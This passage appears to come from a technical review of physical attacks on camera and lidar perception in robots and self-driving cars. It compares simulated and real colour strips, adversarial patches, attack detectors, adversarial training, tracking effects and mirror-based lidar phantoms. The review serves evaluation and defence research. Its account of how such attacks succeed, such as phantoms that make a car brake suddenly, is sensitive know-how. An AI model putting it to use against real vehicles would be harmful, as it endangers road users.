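With fixed settings, the simulated fault also stays in the same place from frame to frame, while real strips can move and change in number. A robot may cope better with a constant fault than with one that changes while it is reaching for the block. Real light can also make the camera darken the whole scene. For the blur attack, the paper does not mention a stabiliser in the robot's cameras, and without one it is unclear how sound would have blurred their pictures.

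Lu and colleagues attribute the resilience of π0 and π0-fast partly to the models' use of several cameras. They do not say whether the real signals reached both of the arm's cameras. If the signals reached both, and the simulated attacks left one view clean, that difference would explain much of the gap.

Weak performance without an attack explains less of the results, because π0 and π0-fast completed all ten of their attempts without one. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT completed only 5 and 8 of ten, so their scores had less room to fall. One hour of demonstrations may still have been too little for any of the models to learn to work with damaged pictures.

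LIBERO may understate the harm an attack does, because a model that has learned where the object always stands can reach it even when the picture is badly damaged. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the target object from a scene, and the model still reached for the place where it usually stood. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found that in 6 of the 10 tasks in LIBERO's object group, the target is in exactly the same position in all 50 standard starting scenes. When they moved the targets by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only positions where another model usually succeeded, π0's success rate fell from 70.5 to 8.6 per cent. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised the tasks.

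Memorised movements are not enough on their own, though. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) stopped π0.5, a later version of π0, from using the image while it chose its actions. Its success rate fell from at least 93.5 per cent to between 0 and 4 per cent. The model evidently needs some information from the image, though perhaps only enough to recognise a familiar scene, which it could still do despite the purple strips. Memorisation also does not protect every model. Zhou and colleagues found it in OpenVLA too, yet simulated truncation reduced OpenVLA's success rate almost to zero.

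Results also depend on how the simulator adds light. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) placed a virtual spotlight inside LIBERO, where it lit the objects and cast shadows. Randomly chosen settings cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small robot model, from 89.4 to 7.8 per cent on the object tasks, and optimised settings cut it to zero. OpenVLA failed similarly under the optimised light, but it still completed 66.8 per cent of the object tasks under Lu and colleagues' strong projection overlay. Some of this gap may arise because a spotlight on the table is a different attack from a projected image, and because optimisation made the spotlight more damaging. However, a pasted pattern cannot produce shadows or change how the objects reflect light.

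Adding the simulated fault to the real arm's live camera feed, with no physical attack, would help to separate these explanations. If the arm then failed as often as it did under the real attack, the simulated pictures would probably be adequate and the problem would lie with LIBERO's tasks. If the arm kept working, the pictures would be too mild. Lu and colleagues do not report such a test.

### What carries over to driving

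The arm's success rates do not apply to cars. The arm worked indoors, close to stationary equipment, whereas a car may pass an attacker within seconds and in daylight. Stopping also counts as a failure for the arm, while slowing down may be the safest response for a car that cannot see.

The warning about simulated pictures applies more widely, because lost rows, added light and exposure control affect the image before any model receives it. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, thought that whether a simulator is realistic enough depends on its purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its sensors.

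Adding faults to a live camera feed would also suit cars. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes tests that are partly real, such as a real vehicle driving among virtual traffic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure software simulation, two partly virtual set-ups and real driving. Pure simulation understated how much real runs vary. Of the three alternatives to real driving, adding virtual objects to real sensor data came closest to what a car's sensors record. Researchers could add colour strips to the data in the same way on a closed track and see how the car responds.

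### Noise taken from real frames

In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on a moving car. They designed printed patches that do not affect detectors until a laser puts a coloured stripe across the camera's picture. To design them, they needed a simulated stripe that matched the real one.

Earlier work, including *Rolling Colors*, added normally distributed noise to the stripe. Liu and colleagues found that the noise from light scattering inside a real lens looks quite different and changes with the angle of the light. They measured this noise by averaging several frames with the laser on, averaging several with it off, and subtracting one average from the other. A black cloth behind the stripe kept the pixels from saturating. Stripes simulated this way matched real ones more closely, by eye and in pixel values.

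A patch designed without adjusting the stripe succeeded in 15.2 per cent of digital tests. Designing the patch and stripe together raised this to 41.8 per cent. Adding the measured noise raised it to 94.4 per cent, so a researcher using only the simpler noise model would have concluded that the attack usually fails.

The rise to 94.4 per cent is a digital result, although it can look like a physical one. Both the patches and the test images were digital. The test images also contained random noise, which gave the last design an advantage because it was made to handle such noise. The table compares the average digital rates with those from a car driving past at five speeds between 10 and 50 km/h.

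| Effect on the detector | Digital tests | Moving car, average | At 10 km/h | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 95.3% | 93.2% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Creating an object | 94.9% | 67.2% | 85.3% | 52.0% |
| Altering an object | 96.9% | 51.6% | 69.3% | 32.0% |

The digital tests closely matched the physical success rate for hiding objects, but greatly overestimated the rates for creating or altering them. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in success at higher speeds to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the camera, which the noise model does not cover. The digital rates also average over more kinds of object, so the two columns are not exactly comparable.

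The headline success rate for the moving car, 91.9 per cent at 50 metres, is based on a more generous measure: the best 50 consecutive frames in a ten-second video. In one test of creating an object, the rate was 50 per cent for the best 50 frames, 25 per cent for the best 100 and 16.7 per cent for the best 150, all based on the same 25 successful frames. A simulated rate calculated over all frames could therefore look too low compared with the 50-frame figure and too high compared with the 150-frame figure.

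### What the image signal processor does to a patch

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested printed patches meant to hide a person from a detector. They concluded that a camera's image signal processor (ISP), another stage that simulations often leave out, weakens such attacks.

Their own digital results mostly suggest the opposite. They tested eight patches without a simulated ISP and with four ISP settings, and the detector missed more people with the ISP in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Part of this increase is unrelated to the attacks, because the detector also missed more people carrying a patch of random noise with the ISP. Compression, normally one of the ISP's last steps, did not reliably weaken the patches either. When Wei and colleagues compressed photographs from their physical tests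 as a defence, the success rate of one patch rose from 70.0 to 90.8 per cent.

The physical tests, with six cameras and 20 pictures per camera for each patch, do show that the camera matters. An older patch called AdvPatch hid the person in 35 per cent of pictures from a Canon camera and in none from an iPhone. Wei and colleagues then compared three versions of their own patch:

- designed without an ISP model, 70.0 per cent success on average
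- designed with an ISP model whose settings varied at random, 68.3 per cent
- designed against the ISP settings that weakened the patch most, 95.8 per cent.

Adding an ISP to the simulation made no real difference by itself. The gain came from searching for the settings under which the patch worked worst. Someone testing a detector could apply the same idea to colour strips by simulating several plausible cameras and reporting the range of results, because a single assumed ISP may be unusually favourable or unfavourable.

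### Errors in both directions

In the same study, one patch did worse in physical tests than in digital ones, and another did better. T-SEA, an earlier patch, succeeded in 44.5 to 53.0 per cent of digital tests, but in the physical tests it worked in only 5 per cent of pictures from one phone and none from the other five cameras. The full version of Wei and colleagues' patch succeeded in 54.4 to 73.8 per cent of digital tests and in 90 to 100 per cent of real pictures, depending on the camera. T-SEA's drop is partly due to scoring, because the patch makes the detector draw several badly placed boxes around a person, and the physical tests counted an attack as a failure even if a box surrounded only half the body.

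*REAP* (2022) gives broader evidence that simulations exaggerate the danger of patches on traffic signs. Its benchmark places patches on more than 14,000 signs in real street photographs and adjusts them for each sign's angle, position and lighting. The patches seemed less dangerous than in earlier work, and success in simpler digital tests did not predict success under these more realistic conditions.

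Simulated tests can also miss real failures. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) added patches of noise to the camera images used to steer a small rover, first in a simulator and then on the real vehicle. When the simulated rover failed, the real one also failed 95 per cent of the time. But the simulator predicted only 67 per cent of the real failures, so about a third came from disturbances that had caused no failure in simulation.

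Whether a simulator overstates or understates an attack may depend on how the attack works. A simulator that leaves out the lens, exposure control and ISP tends to overstate an attack that relies on exact colours and shapes, as with Man and colleagues' projected signs. It probably understates a crude fault such as truncation, which only has to damage the picture, because the disturbances it omits would add to the damage. Lu and colleagues' camera results fit the second pattern, although unmatched intensity could explain them equally well. Until researchers have compared a simulator with hardware for the fault in question, the simulated success rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate of a real attack.

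## Training models and attack detectors on simulated data

Simulated attacks may still be useful for training even if they can't be used to predict how often a real attack will succeed. In adversarial training, researchers train a model on attacked images labeled with the correct answers, so that it learns to detect a car behind a purple strip as well as in a clean image. This usually takes hundreds or thousands of images, far more than researchers could easily photograph under attack. Researchers have also used simulated images to train attack detectors, programs that raise an alarm when someone interferes with the camera. Both uses assume that training on simulated attacks also works against real ones, which nobody appears to have tested directly.

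### Moving the labels with the picture

An object detector learns by comparing its own boxes with labelled ones. Lost rows move the scene up, so training on unchanged labels would make the detector draw its boxes too low. The error would also vary with the number of rows each picture had lost, so the detector could not learn one fixed correction.

Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust each box. If its centre is at row c and its height is h, the new values are

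c′ = c − n₁ and h′ = h − n₂

where n₁ is the number of rows lost above the centre and n₂ is the number lost inside the box. The width and horizontal position stay the same.

Suppose a car's box covers rows 200 to 299, so its centre is at 250 and its height is 100, and the receiver loses rows 100, 160, 220 and 280. Three of the lost rows are above the centre, so the centre moves to 247. Two are inside the box, so the height falls to 98. The box now covers rows 198 to 295. Following the car's edges gives the same answer. The top row has two lost rows above it and moves from 200 to 198, and the bottom row has four above it and moves from 299 to 295.

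The rule is exact only when the box loses the same number of rows above its centre as below it. If the receiver lost row 210 instead of row 280, the car would still cover rows 198 to 295, but n₁ would be 4 and the label would be one row too high. An error of one row hardly matters for a large car, but it matters more for a distant one. If a car 10 pixels high lost two rows from its upper half, the label and the car would each be 8 rows high and overlap in 7, an IoU of 7/9, or 0.78. Moving the top and bottom edges separately, each by the number of rows lost above it, would avoid the error.

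### Fine-tuning object detectors on colour strips

To test the training, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 random images from COCO's validation set, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. They took three object detectors that already worked and trained them further (fine-tuned them) for 150 epochs, or passes through the 700 images. One copy of each detector trained on images with simulated strips, and another, the control, trained on the clean originals. The table gives mAP50:95.

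| Detector | Clean images, no fine-tuning | Attacked images, no fine-tuning | Attacked images, after clean fine-tuning | Attacked images, after strip training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Strip training recovered about a third of what DETR and YOLOX had lost to the attack, and about a fifth of what Faster R-CNN had lost. YOLOX regained a larger share on mAP75, which requires more precise box placement, recovering 0.06 of the 0.10 it had lost.

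Zhang and colleagues write that the control, fine-tuning on clean images, left the attacked scores of DETR and YOLOX largely unchanged, but the scores fell by 0.03 and 0.04. YOLOX's whole gain from strip training is only 0.03. The scores may have fallen because the models memorised the 700 pictures over 150 passes. If the same thing happened to the strip-trained copies, the before-and-after comparison understates the benefit of seeing strips, which is 0.09 for DETR and 0.07 for YOLOX when measured against the control. For Faster R-CNN, the benefit is smaller than the before-and-after comparison suggests, because clean fine-tuning alone produced half of the gain. The remaining 0.02 is not much for a single result on 300 images.

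Zhang and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned detectors score on clean images. Guo and colleagues, who suggest adversarial training against flickering light on traffic signs, warn that it may worsen recognition when there is no attack. If strip training lowered YOLOX's clean score by 0.01, then with a gain of 0.03 under attack, its average score would rise only if more than a quarter of all images were attacked. An average is a crude guide to safety because an attacker would probably pick dangerous moments, but almost all driving takes place without an attack, and a small loss there could outweigh a larger gain under attack.

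### Training robot models on six attacks

Lu and colleagues did measure how training on attacked data affected results on clean pictures, using the four robot-control models from their simulated and physical tests. They trained each model first on clean data, then on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the data was attacked. The program picked one of the six camera attacks and its strength at random. The table gives the average success rate over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, in per cent, before and after this training. All the attacks in the table are at medium strength.

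| Simulated attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 → 74 | 97 → 96 | 94 → 92 | 86 → 86 |
| Laser blinding | 53 → 70 | 95 → 97 | 92 → 92 | 84 → 85 |
| Light projection | 42 → 45 | 96 → 96 | 91 → 92 | 85 → 85 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 43 → 62 | 96 → 96 | 92 → 92 | 84 → 84 |
| Frame truncation | 4 → 16 | 75 → 93 | 84 → 91 | 81 → 82 |
| Laser colour strip | 24 → 68 | 90 → 96 | 90 → 92 | 79 → 85 |
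| Acoustic blur | 0 → 44 | 68 → 97 | 89 → 93 | 79 → 84 |

OpenVLA improved the most, particularly against blur and the laser colour strip. On the object tasks, its success rate under blur rose from 0 to 66.6 per cent. The two π models had little to regain because medium attacks had barely harmed them. Performance fell in 19 of the 96 combinations of model, attack and task group, by at most 2.6 percentage points, although Lu and colleagues write that it improved across the board.

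Training barely helped OpenVLA against projected light, and the paper does not explain why. Truncation also remained a serious problem, and OpenVLA still failed every long task. Training cannot restore the information in the missing rows. OpenVLA-OFT, which combines several cameras with readings of the arm's own position, recovered much better, perhaps because its other inputs supplied some of the missing information.

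Lu and colleagues report an average drop in success of about 3 per cent on clean tasks. That matches the drop for OpenVLA, 2.9 percentage points, but the average over all four models is 1.4. The largest single drop was on π0's long tasks, where success fell from 85.2 to 77.4 per cent.

Lu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, meaning ones unlike the training data. But every attack in the test came from one of the six programs that had produced the training data. Some of those programs also put the damage in a predictable place. The laser colour strip always covers the middle third of the picture, and medium truncation always removes the rows between 20 and 40 per cent of the way down. A model could learn to compensate for those missing rows and still fail when a real attack removes different ones. Training on five attacks and testing on the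 sixth would be a better check. Lu and colleagues report no physical trials of the retrained models, although the camera attacks did far more harm on the real arm than in the simulator.

### Attack detectors with almost perfect scores

Köhler and colleagues built their attack detector into existing object detectors. A small set of added layers takes the output of the network's first layer, which responds to simple features such as edges, and classifies the frame as attacked or clean. Only the added layers needed training. To make attacked frames, they overlaid about 6,500 laser patterns, all recorded with the Axis surveillance camera, on frames from 180 BDD100K videos. They split both the patterns and the frames 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. The table gives the errors on 3,560 test frames.

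| Network | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 98.8% | 32 | 10 |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 99.5% | 18 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 99.6% | 7 | 9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 25 | 11 |

The extra layers added at most 1.4 per cent to the computing time, which would not prevent a manufacturer from using them, but false alarms might. If half of the test frames were clean, ten false alarms are 0.56 per cent of them, or about one every six seconds at 30 frames a second. A system could wait for several alarms in a row, but this would prevent fewer false alarms than it seems, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same error. Zhang and colleagues overlook this in their 2026 detection study when they multiply a miss rate of 2.7 per cent by itself 30 times and conclude that an attacker has practically no chance of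 going unnoticed for a second. If a signal is weak enough to be missed in one frame, the detector will probably miss it in the next frame too.

In their CARLA study, Sahu and colleagues trained an attack detector on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, where it made no errors. The detector compares pictures from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and labels the later set as clean, blurred, covered with colour strips, or digitally altered. The change of route shows that the detector had not simply memorised the streets. But the attack programs were the same on both routes, and CARLA rendered all the pictures.

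Methods trained only on clean pictures did much worse. Two of them detected the blur perfectly but scored only about 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, at separating colour strips from everything else. The perfect detector's advantage therefore seems to come from training on these particular strips, so it matters that real strips look the same.

### What a model can learn from a simulator

When the training and test images come from one simulator, a model can score well by recognising traces the simulator leaves in the images. For example, Lu and colleagues' colour-strip program makes red and blue exactly equal at every pixel inside a strip, so an attack detector could easily find every simulated strip by looking for long rows of such pixels. In a real strip, red and blue usually differ because the camera multiplies them by different gains, so this detector would miss it.

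The laser overlays may contain a similar trace. Because Köhler and colleagues masked out the darkest pixels of each pattern, the added light stops abruptly at the edge of each band instead of fading out. The network's first layer is well suited to detecting such an edge, but it is unknown whether the trained layers use it. One could test this by recording an ordinary reflection or lens flare with the same camera, pasting it into clean frames in the same way, and counting the alarms.

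Row dropping needs its own control because converting finished photographs to raw values and back may slightly change the image even outside the strip. Some of the gain from strip training could come from adapting to these changes. Putting the control group's clean images through the same conversion, without dropping any rows, would separate the two effects.

Training on real recordings does not remove the problem by itself. In the 2026 detection study, Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on narrow slices of 90 real attacked street images. These classifiers separated attacked from clean slices almost perfectly, even when a slice was one pixel wide. However, the researchers took 100 slices from each image and describe dividing the slices, not the images, between training and testing, so slices of the same image could appear in both. They also say that classifiers working on the visible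 picture would need much more diverse data to cope with new surroundings.

Their main detector needs no simulated attacks and hardly any training. It measures how much the readings of a sensor's covered pixels vary, and raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold. On real attacks with four sensors, it scored between 0.980 and 0.996 on the same scale from chance to perfect. But the best threshold varied by sensor, from 3.0 for the OV5647 to 5.8 for the IMX708. Since even this single number needs a new setting for each sensor, a detector with 1.1 million parameters, like that of Sahu and colleagues, may well need retraining too.

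### Repairing or discarding damaged rows

Some defences try to repair the image and leave the perception model unchanged. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first measured how much of the harm comes from missing rows and how much from false colours. They deleted between 16 and 76 rows from 495 ImageNet photographs, which they give as 10 to 50 per cent of the height, and simulated each loss with and without colour strips. The strips accounted for about 74 per cent of the drop in a classifier's accuracy. Their share may be higher in a real attack, because the strongest attacks in the monitor experiment removed only about 30 of the sensor's 1,944 rows, or 1.5 per cent.

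Their repair replaces each lost pixel with the median of the three-by-three block around it. It restored part of the accuracy at moderate losses but helped less as more rows disappeared. They tested it only on simulated attacks, where the deleted rows are known. A real camera does not report which rows were lost. A receiver that could report them could also leave each lost row blank, and the repair would then only have to fill in single rows.

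According to Zhang and colleagues, a later version of the work, *Anti-ESIA* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead deliberately discards part of the image and preserves at least about 80 per cent of a model's original performance. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the model and the attack, because YOLOX kept 80 per cent of its mAP50:95 in the fine-tuning study with no defence.

Discarding every strip would be risky for driving. If an attack removes 30 rows at random positions, they divide the picture into 31 stretches, 15 of which are strips, so the strips cover about 48 per cent of the picture on average. A classifier may still recognise a dog from what remains, but a car could lose sight of a pedestrian. A planner given the positions of the missing rows can treat them as unseen and slow down, which is safer than treating them as empty road.

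### A test on real recordings

To find out whether the training transfers, researchers would train a model only on simulated attacks and test it on real recordings from cameras and signal settings that played no part in building the simulator. Several versions of the same model should take the test:

- the original model
- one fine-tuned on clean images that have gone through the simulator's conversion steps
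- one fine-tuned on a crude imitation, such as plain grey bars
- one fine-tuned on the full simulation
- one fine-tuned on real attack images from a different camera.

If training on the full simulation helps no more than training on grey bars, the model has mainly learned to cope with missing parts of the picture, and simulating the physics of the strips adds little. The version trained on real images shows how much improvement is possible. Each version also needs to be tested on clean images, and an attack detector needs to be tested on many hours of ordinary driving, with lens flare, flickering lamps and purple signs that could set off false alarms.

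No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for sensor-level attacks. Zhang and colleagues name it as future work, and Sahu and colleagues leave tests outside the simulator to later research. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* reports more broadly that real-world validation of attacks on robot perception remains weaker than digital evaluation. Research on bad weather does not provide the missing evidence either. Agnihotri and colleagues found that artificial faults can help predict how models score in real conditions, but they did not test whether training on those faults helps.

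A first version of the test would need no new equipment, because Zhang and colleagues already have 300 labelled photographs of real attacks from the monitor experiment. These photographs show pictures from COCO's test set, so they do not overlap with the fine-tuning images, which came from its validation set. Running the three strip-trained detectors and their controls on the photographs would show whether the gains also appear on real strips. Most of the photographs come from one type of sensor connected to a Raspberry Pi, so the next step would be to test the detectors on the 94 pairs from the bridge and the *GlitchHiker* recordings from two dashboard cameras.

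## Lidar, sensor fusion and moving vehicles

Even a detector that works well on attacked images is only one of the parts that determine whether a car brakes. Most image tests score each image separately, but a moving car receives many images a second. Its software stores information from recent images, compares the camera with other sensors, and checks whether anything is in the car's path. Each of these steps can cancel an error from a single image, and some can make it worse.

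### One missed frame and a long run of them

The tracker is the part of the software that links the detector's boxes from successive frames into a track, a record of one object's position and speed. If the detector misses the object, the tracker keeps the track and estimates the object's position from its last known speed. After too many misses in a row, it deletes the track.

Suppose a car receives ten frames a second and is closing on a slower vehicle at 10 metres per second. Its tracker deletes a track after missing the vehicle in five frames in a row, which takes half a second.

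| Frame | True distance | Detector | Distance in the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | found | 30 m |
| 2 | 29 m | missed | 29 m (estimated) |
| 3 | 28 m | found | 28 m |
| 4 to 7 | 27 to 24 m | missed | 27 to 24 m (estimated) |
| 8 | 23 m | missed | track deleted |

The miss in frame 2 does no harm. After frame 8, the planner no longer has any record of a vehicle that the car will reach in 2.3 seconds. The position estimates also get worse during a long gap in detections. If the vehicle ahead starts braking at 5 metres per second squared just after the last detection, its estimated position is off by 2.5 centimetres after one missed frame and 62.5 centimetres after five.

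The pattern of the misses can therefore matter more than their number. A detector that misses the vehicle in 30 per cent of frames, independently each time, takes an average of 586 frames, or about a minute, to miss five in a row. If another detector has the same score per frame but its misses come in one three-second block every ten seconds, the tracker loses the vehicle during every block.

Köhler and colleagues measured how many objects their laser bands hid, but they chose the patterns at random, so their figures do not measure how long an object would stay hidden. A real band can move slowly. They give the example of a camera that takes 30.0025 frames a second instead of 30. If the laser pulsed exactly 30 times a second, the band would take about 400 seconds to drift through the whole picture. It could cover or miss the same distant car for many seconds.

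Many trackers ignore a new object until the detector has found it several times, which removes false objects that appear only briefly. Once a false object has a track, however, the tracker keeps that track through frames in which the object does not appear.

### How errors spread or die out between modules

In their survey of 121 papers, Zhang and colleagues draw a graph for each attack, with arrows from the first sensor error to the final effect on the vehicle. Each arrow has a condition, such as "the camera dominates sensor fusion". They also grade each error for precision (how well the attacker controls it) and continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame). An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames has at most medium continuity at first, but tracking can raise this to high by filling the gaps.

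The graphs are based on expert judgement. For each one, two experts drew separate versions and then settled their differences. When 15 specialists reviewed a selection, at least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The graphs are useful for finding possible paths, but they cannot give the probability of a crash.

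Many errors disappear at sensor fusion, where the car combines data from several sensors. If an attack removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. Yet of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the car's own position), only four had been tested against fusion. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found a similar gap. Seven examined fusion, and 15 included real-world tests.

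Ordinary engineering choices stop other errors. Apollo smooths each object's recorded path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked car seem to shift slightly could therefore fool a prediction model tested on its own but have no effect on Apollo. Errors in reading signs or predicting movement usually cause harm only in particular traffic situations, whereas a false obstacle directly ahead can make the car brake almost anywhere.

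Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated three ways for errors to grow, by altering data from nuScenes:

- They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction model, so the car had no predicted path even though the detector had found it in every frame.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The fusion model then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
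- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. In one example, the prediction model then expected another vehicle to accelerate towards the car.

These are individual examples on recorded data, with no vehicle responding. The first is still relevant to camera tests, because a colour strip that only changes the class the detector assigns to an object might do as much harm as one that hides the object.

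### What lidar spoofing can physically produce

Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of infrared light and timing their echoes. If c is the speed of light and Δt the time until the echo returns, the distance is

d = c·Δt/2

If a lidar pulse's echo returns after 200 billionths of a second, the object is 30 metres away. The direction of the pulse gives the object's direction, and many such measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of dots. In a spoofing attack, the attacker's light adds false echoes or masks real ones. Each false echo has to arrive at the right moment, since an error of one billionth of a second moves the resulting point by 15 centimetres.

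A simulator can place any number of fake lidar points anywhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, real equipment can create only a limited number of points within a narrow range of angles, and the results depend on the model of lidar. Nearby objects are especially difficult to fake, which with modern sensors and robust detectors means anything closer than about 5 metres.

Geometry explains much of this. If a lidar's measurements are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 vertically, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would produce about 120 points at 30 metres and more than 4,000 at 5 metres. A sparse cluster might pass for a distant car, but it would have too few points for a nearby one.

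This limits the effect on braking, because an emergency stop usually requires an obstacle close ahead. Zhang and colleagues consider a less direct attack more feasible, in which the false vehicle appears farther away and seems to move. The prediction model may then forecast that it will cross the car's path, causing the planner to brake. This attack only works if the phantom persists and moves convincingly over many scans, which cannot be tested with single scans.

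Some newer lidars are harder to attack because they vary the timing of their pulses at random or give them a recognisable signature, so the receiver can reject light that does not match. These measures do not stop every attack, and Zhang and colleagues cite attacks on newer lidars. Earlier simulations often optimised the exact position of each false point, and Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear how reliably real equipment could reproduce the results. A realistic simulator would need to limit the number and angle of false points for each lidar model and use a measured chance of success per scan. It would also need separate measurements at driving speed, because the attacker's angle and distance from the lidar then change between scans.

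### False returns fitted to field measurements

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025), a study of mirrors, comes closer to this standard. It measured the false points that mirrors create, fitted formulas to them, and used the formulas in CARLA. A mirror redirects the lidar's own pulses, so their timing and signature are genuine, and checking them would probably not expose the attack.

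A lidar calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line. If a pulse bounces off a mirror 4 metres from the lidar, hits a surface 3 metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the lidar reports an object 7 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have reached it.

To measure the false points, Yahia and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar at no more than 8 km/h past mirrors of three sizes and three tilts. They compared each run with a matching run without a mirror and kept the points that appeared only with the mirror. They then fitted one formula each for the chance that false points appear, their number, their sideways position and their distance.

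The chance of false points appearing depends on the distance d between the lidar and the mirror:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−k(d − d_min))) × 1/(1 + e^(k(d − d_max)))

Between d_min and d_max, the chance is close to 1. The fitted value of k is 15 per metre, so the chance drops to about 5 per cent only 20 centimetres outside those limits. The number of points is

N = c₀ · A^β · cos^γ(θ) · exp(−(d − μ)²/(2σ²))

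where A is the mirror's area, θ is its tilt, μ is the distance that gives the most points, and the other symbols are fitted constants. For each lidar scan, the simulator calculates P and draws a random number to decide whether the phantom appears. If it does, the program calculates N, scatters that many points around the predicted position, and adds them to the scan.

The simulated reflection is simpler than a real one. In field tests, large mirrors produced a flat, connected surface, but the simulator always produces a rounded cluster with the same spread. It also leaves the rest of the scan unchanged, although a real mirror blocks the view behind it. Its formulas cover only false objects, so it does not reproduce the removal of real ones. In separate trials with a parked car, a mirror removed a traffic cone from the lidar data at every tilt tested.

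### How well the mirror simulation matches

Yahia and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in their measurements that the formulas account for. It is about 0.85 for the number of points, 0.98 for sideways position and 0.92 for distance. For the chance of appearing, it is above 0.87 in each of the nine combinations of size and tilt. The researchers do not describe setting aside any recordings for testing, so these values measure how well the formulas fit the data used to derive them, not how well they predict results at a new site.

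The formula for the number of points can underestimate the effect of the mirror's area. At one tilt, increasing the area from 0.18 to 0.60 square metres raised the measured peak from 25 points to over 400, a factor of at least 16. With the published exponent of 1.25, the formula gives a factor of only 4.5.

The CARLA results do not match the published formula either. The table compares the point counts listed for three simulated set-ups, each with a different tilt, with the counts the formula gives.

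| Mirror area | Distance | Points listed for CARLA | Points from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 m² | 4 m | about 200 | 142 |
| 0.36 m² | 5 m | about 55 | 85 |
| 0.60 m² | 7 m | about 25 | 3 |

The first row is the hardest to explain because it lists eight times the field maximum of 25 points for that size and tilt. According to the formula for P, a phantom should also appear in only about one scan in 1,900 at that distance. The simulated car might have met the phantom closer to the mirror, but that wouldn't explain the number of points, because the field maximum covers all distances. The published coefficients may contain errors, or the simulator may have used different ones. Until someone resolves this, the three simulated set-ups are weak evidence about mirrors of those sizes.

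In all three set-ups in CARLA, the phantom made a car brake from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. Whether the cars collide also depends on the second car. If both brake equally hard from 25 km/h and the second reacts one second late, the gap between them must be at least 6.9 metres to avoid a crash.

The real test used a Kia Soul running Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a detector that works on lidar data. With two mirror tiles, the detector reported an object of unknown type. With four, it classified the object as a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six, the confidence rose to 74 per cent. When Autoware drove the Kia at 8 km/h towards the six-tile mirror, the Kia stopped for the nonexistent car, sometimes abruptly and in the middle of a turn. The real test shows that false lidar points can pass through detection and planning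 to the brakes, although only the simulation produced a collision.

Higher speed may also make the attack less effective. With the published coefficients, d_min and d_max are 2.2 to 3.0 metres apart, depending on the mirror's size. A lidar with ten scans a second would record the phantom in 10 to 14 scans at 8 km/h, but in only three or four at 25 km/h and about two at 50 km/h. A tracker that waits for three detections might therefore ignore it at 50 km/h. These estimates extend formulas from slow driving well beyond the measured range, as the CARLA test also did, but they show why the result at 8 km/h cannot be assumed to hold in faster traffic.

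### A fake object in both data streams

A camera might expose a mirror phantom, because its image would show no car where the lidar detected one. The driving system would still need a way to resolve the disagreement. Rejecting every object detected by only one sensor would be dangerous, because at night the lidar may correctly detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the data from both sensors show the same nonexistent object. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, which contains paired camera pictures and lidar scans. In each scene, they pasted a car or pedestrian into the picture and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead. A fusion system based on the detector PointPillars then processed both. A phantom counted as detected if the system placed it roughly where intended and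 gave it the right class with a confidence above 0.5.

| Fake object | Detected | Average confidence when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 (83%) | 0.56 |

The overall rate was 85.5 per cent. The average confidence score for pedestrians was only just above 0.5, the minimum for a detection to count, although Khan and Hasan describe the scores as alarmingly high. A planner that requires a confidence of 0.6 might ignore many of these phantoms.

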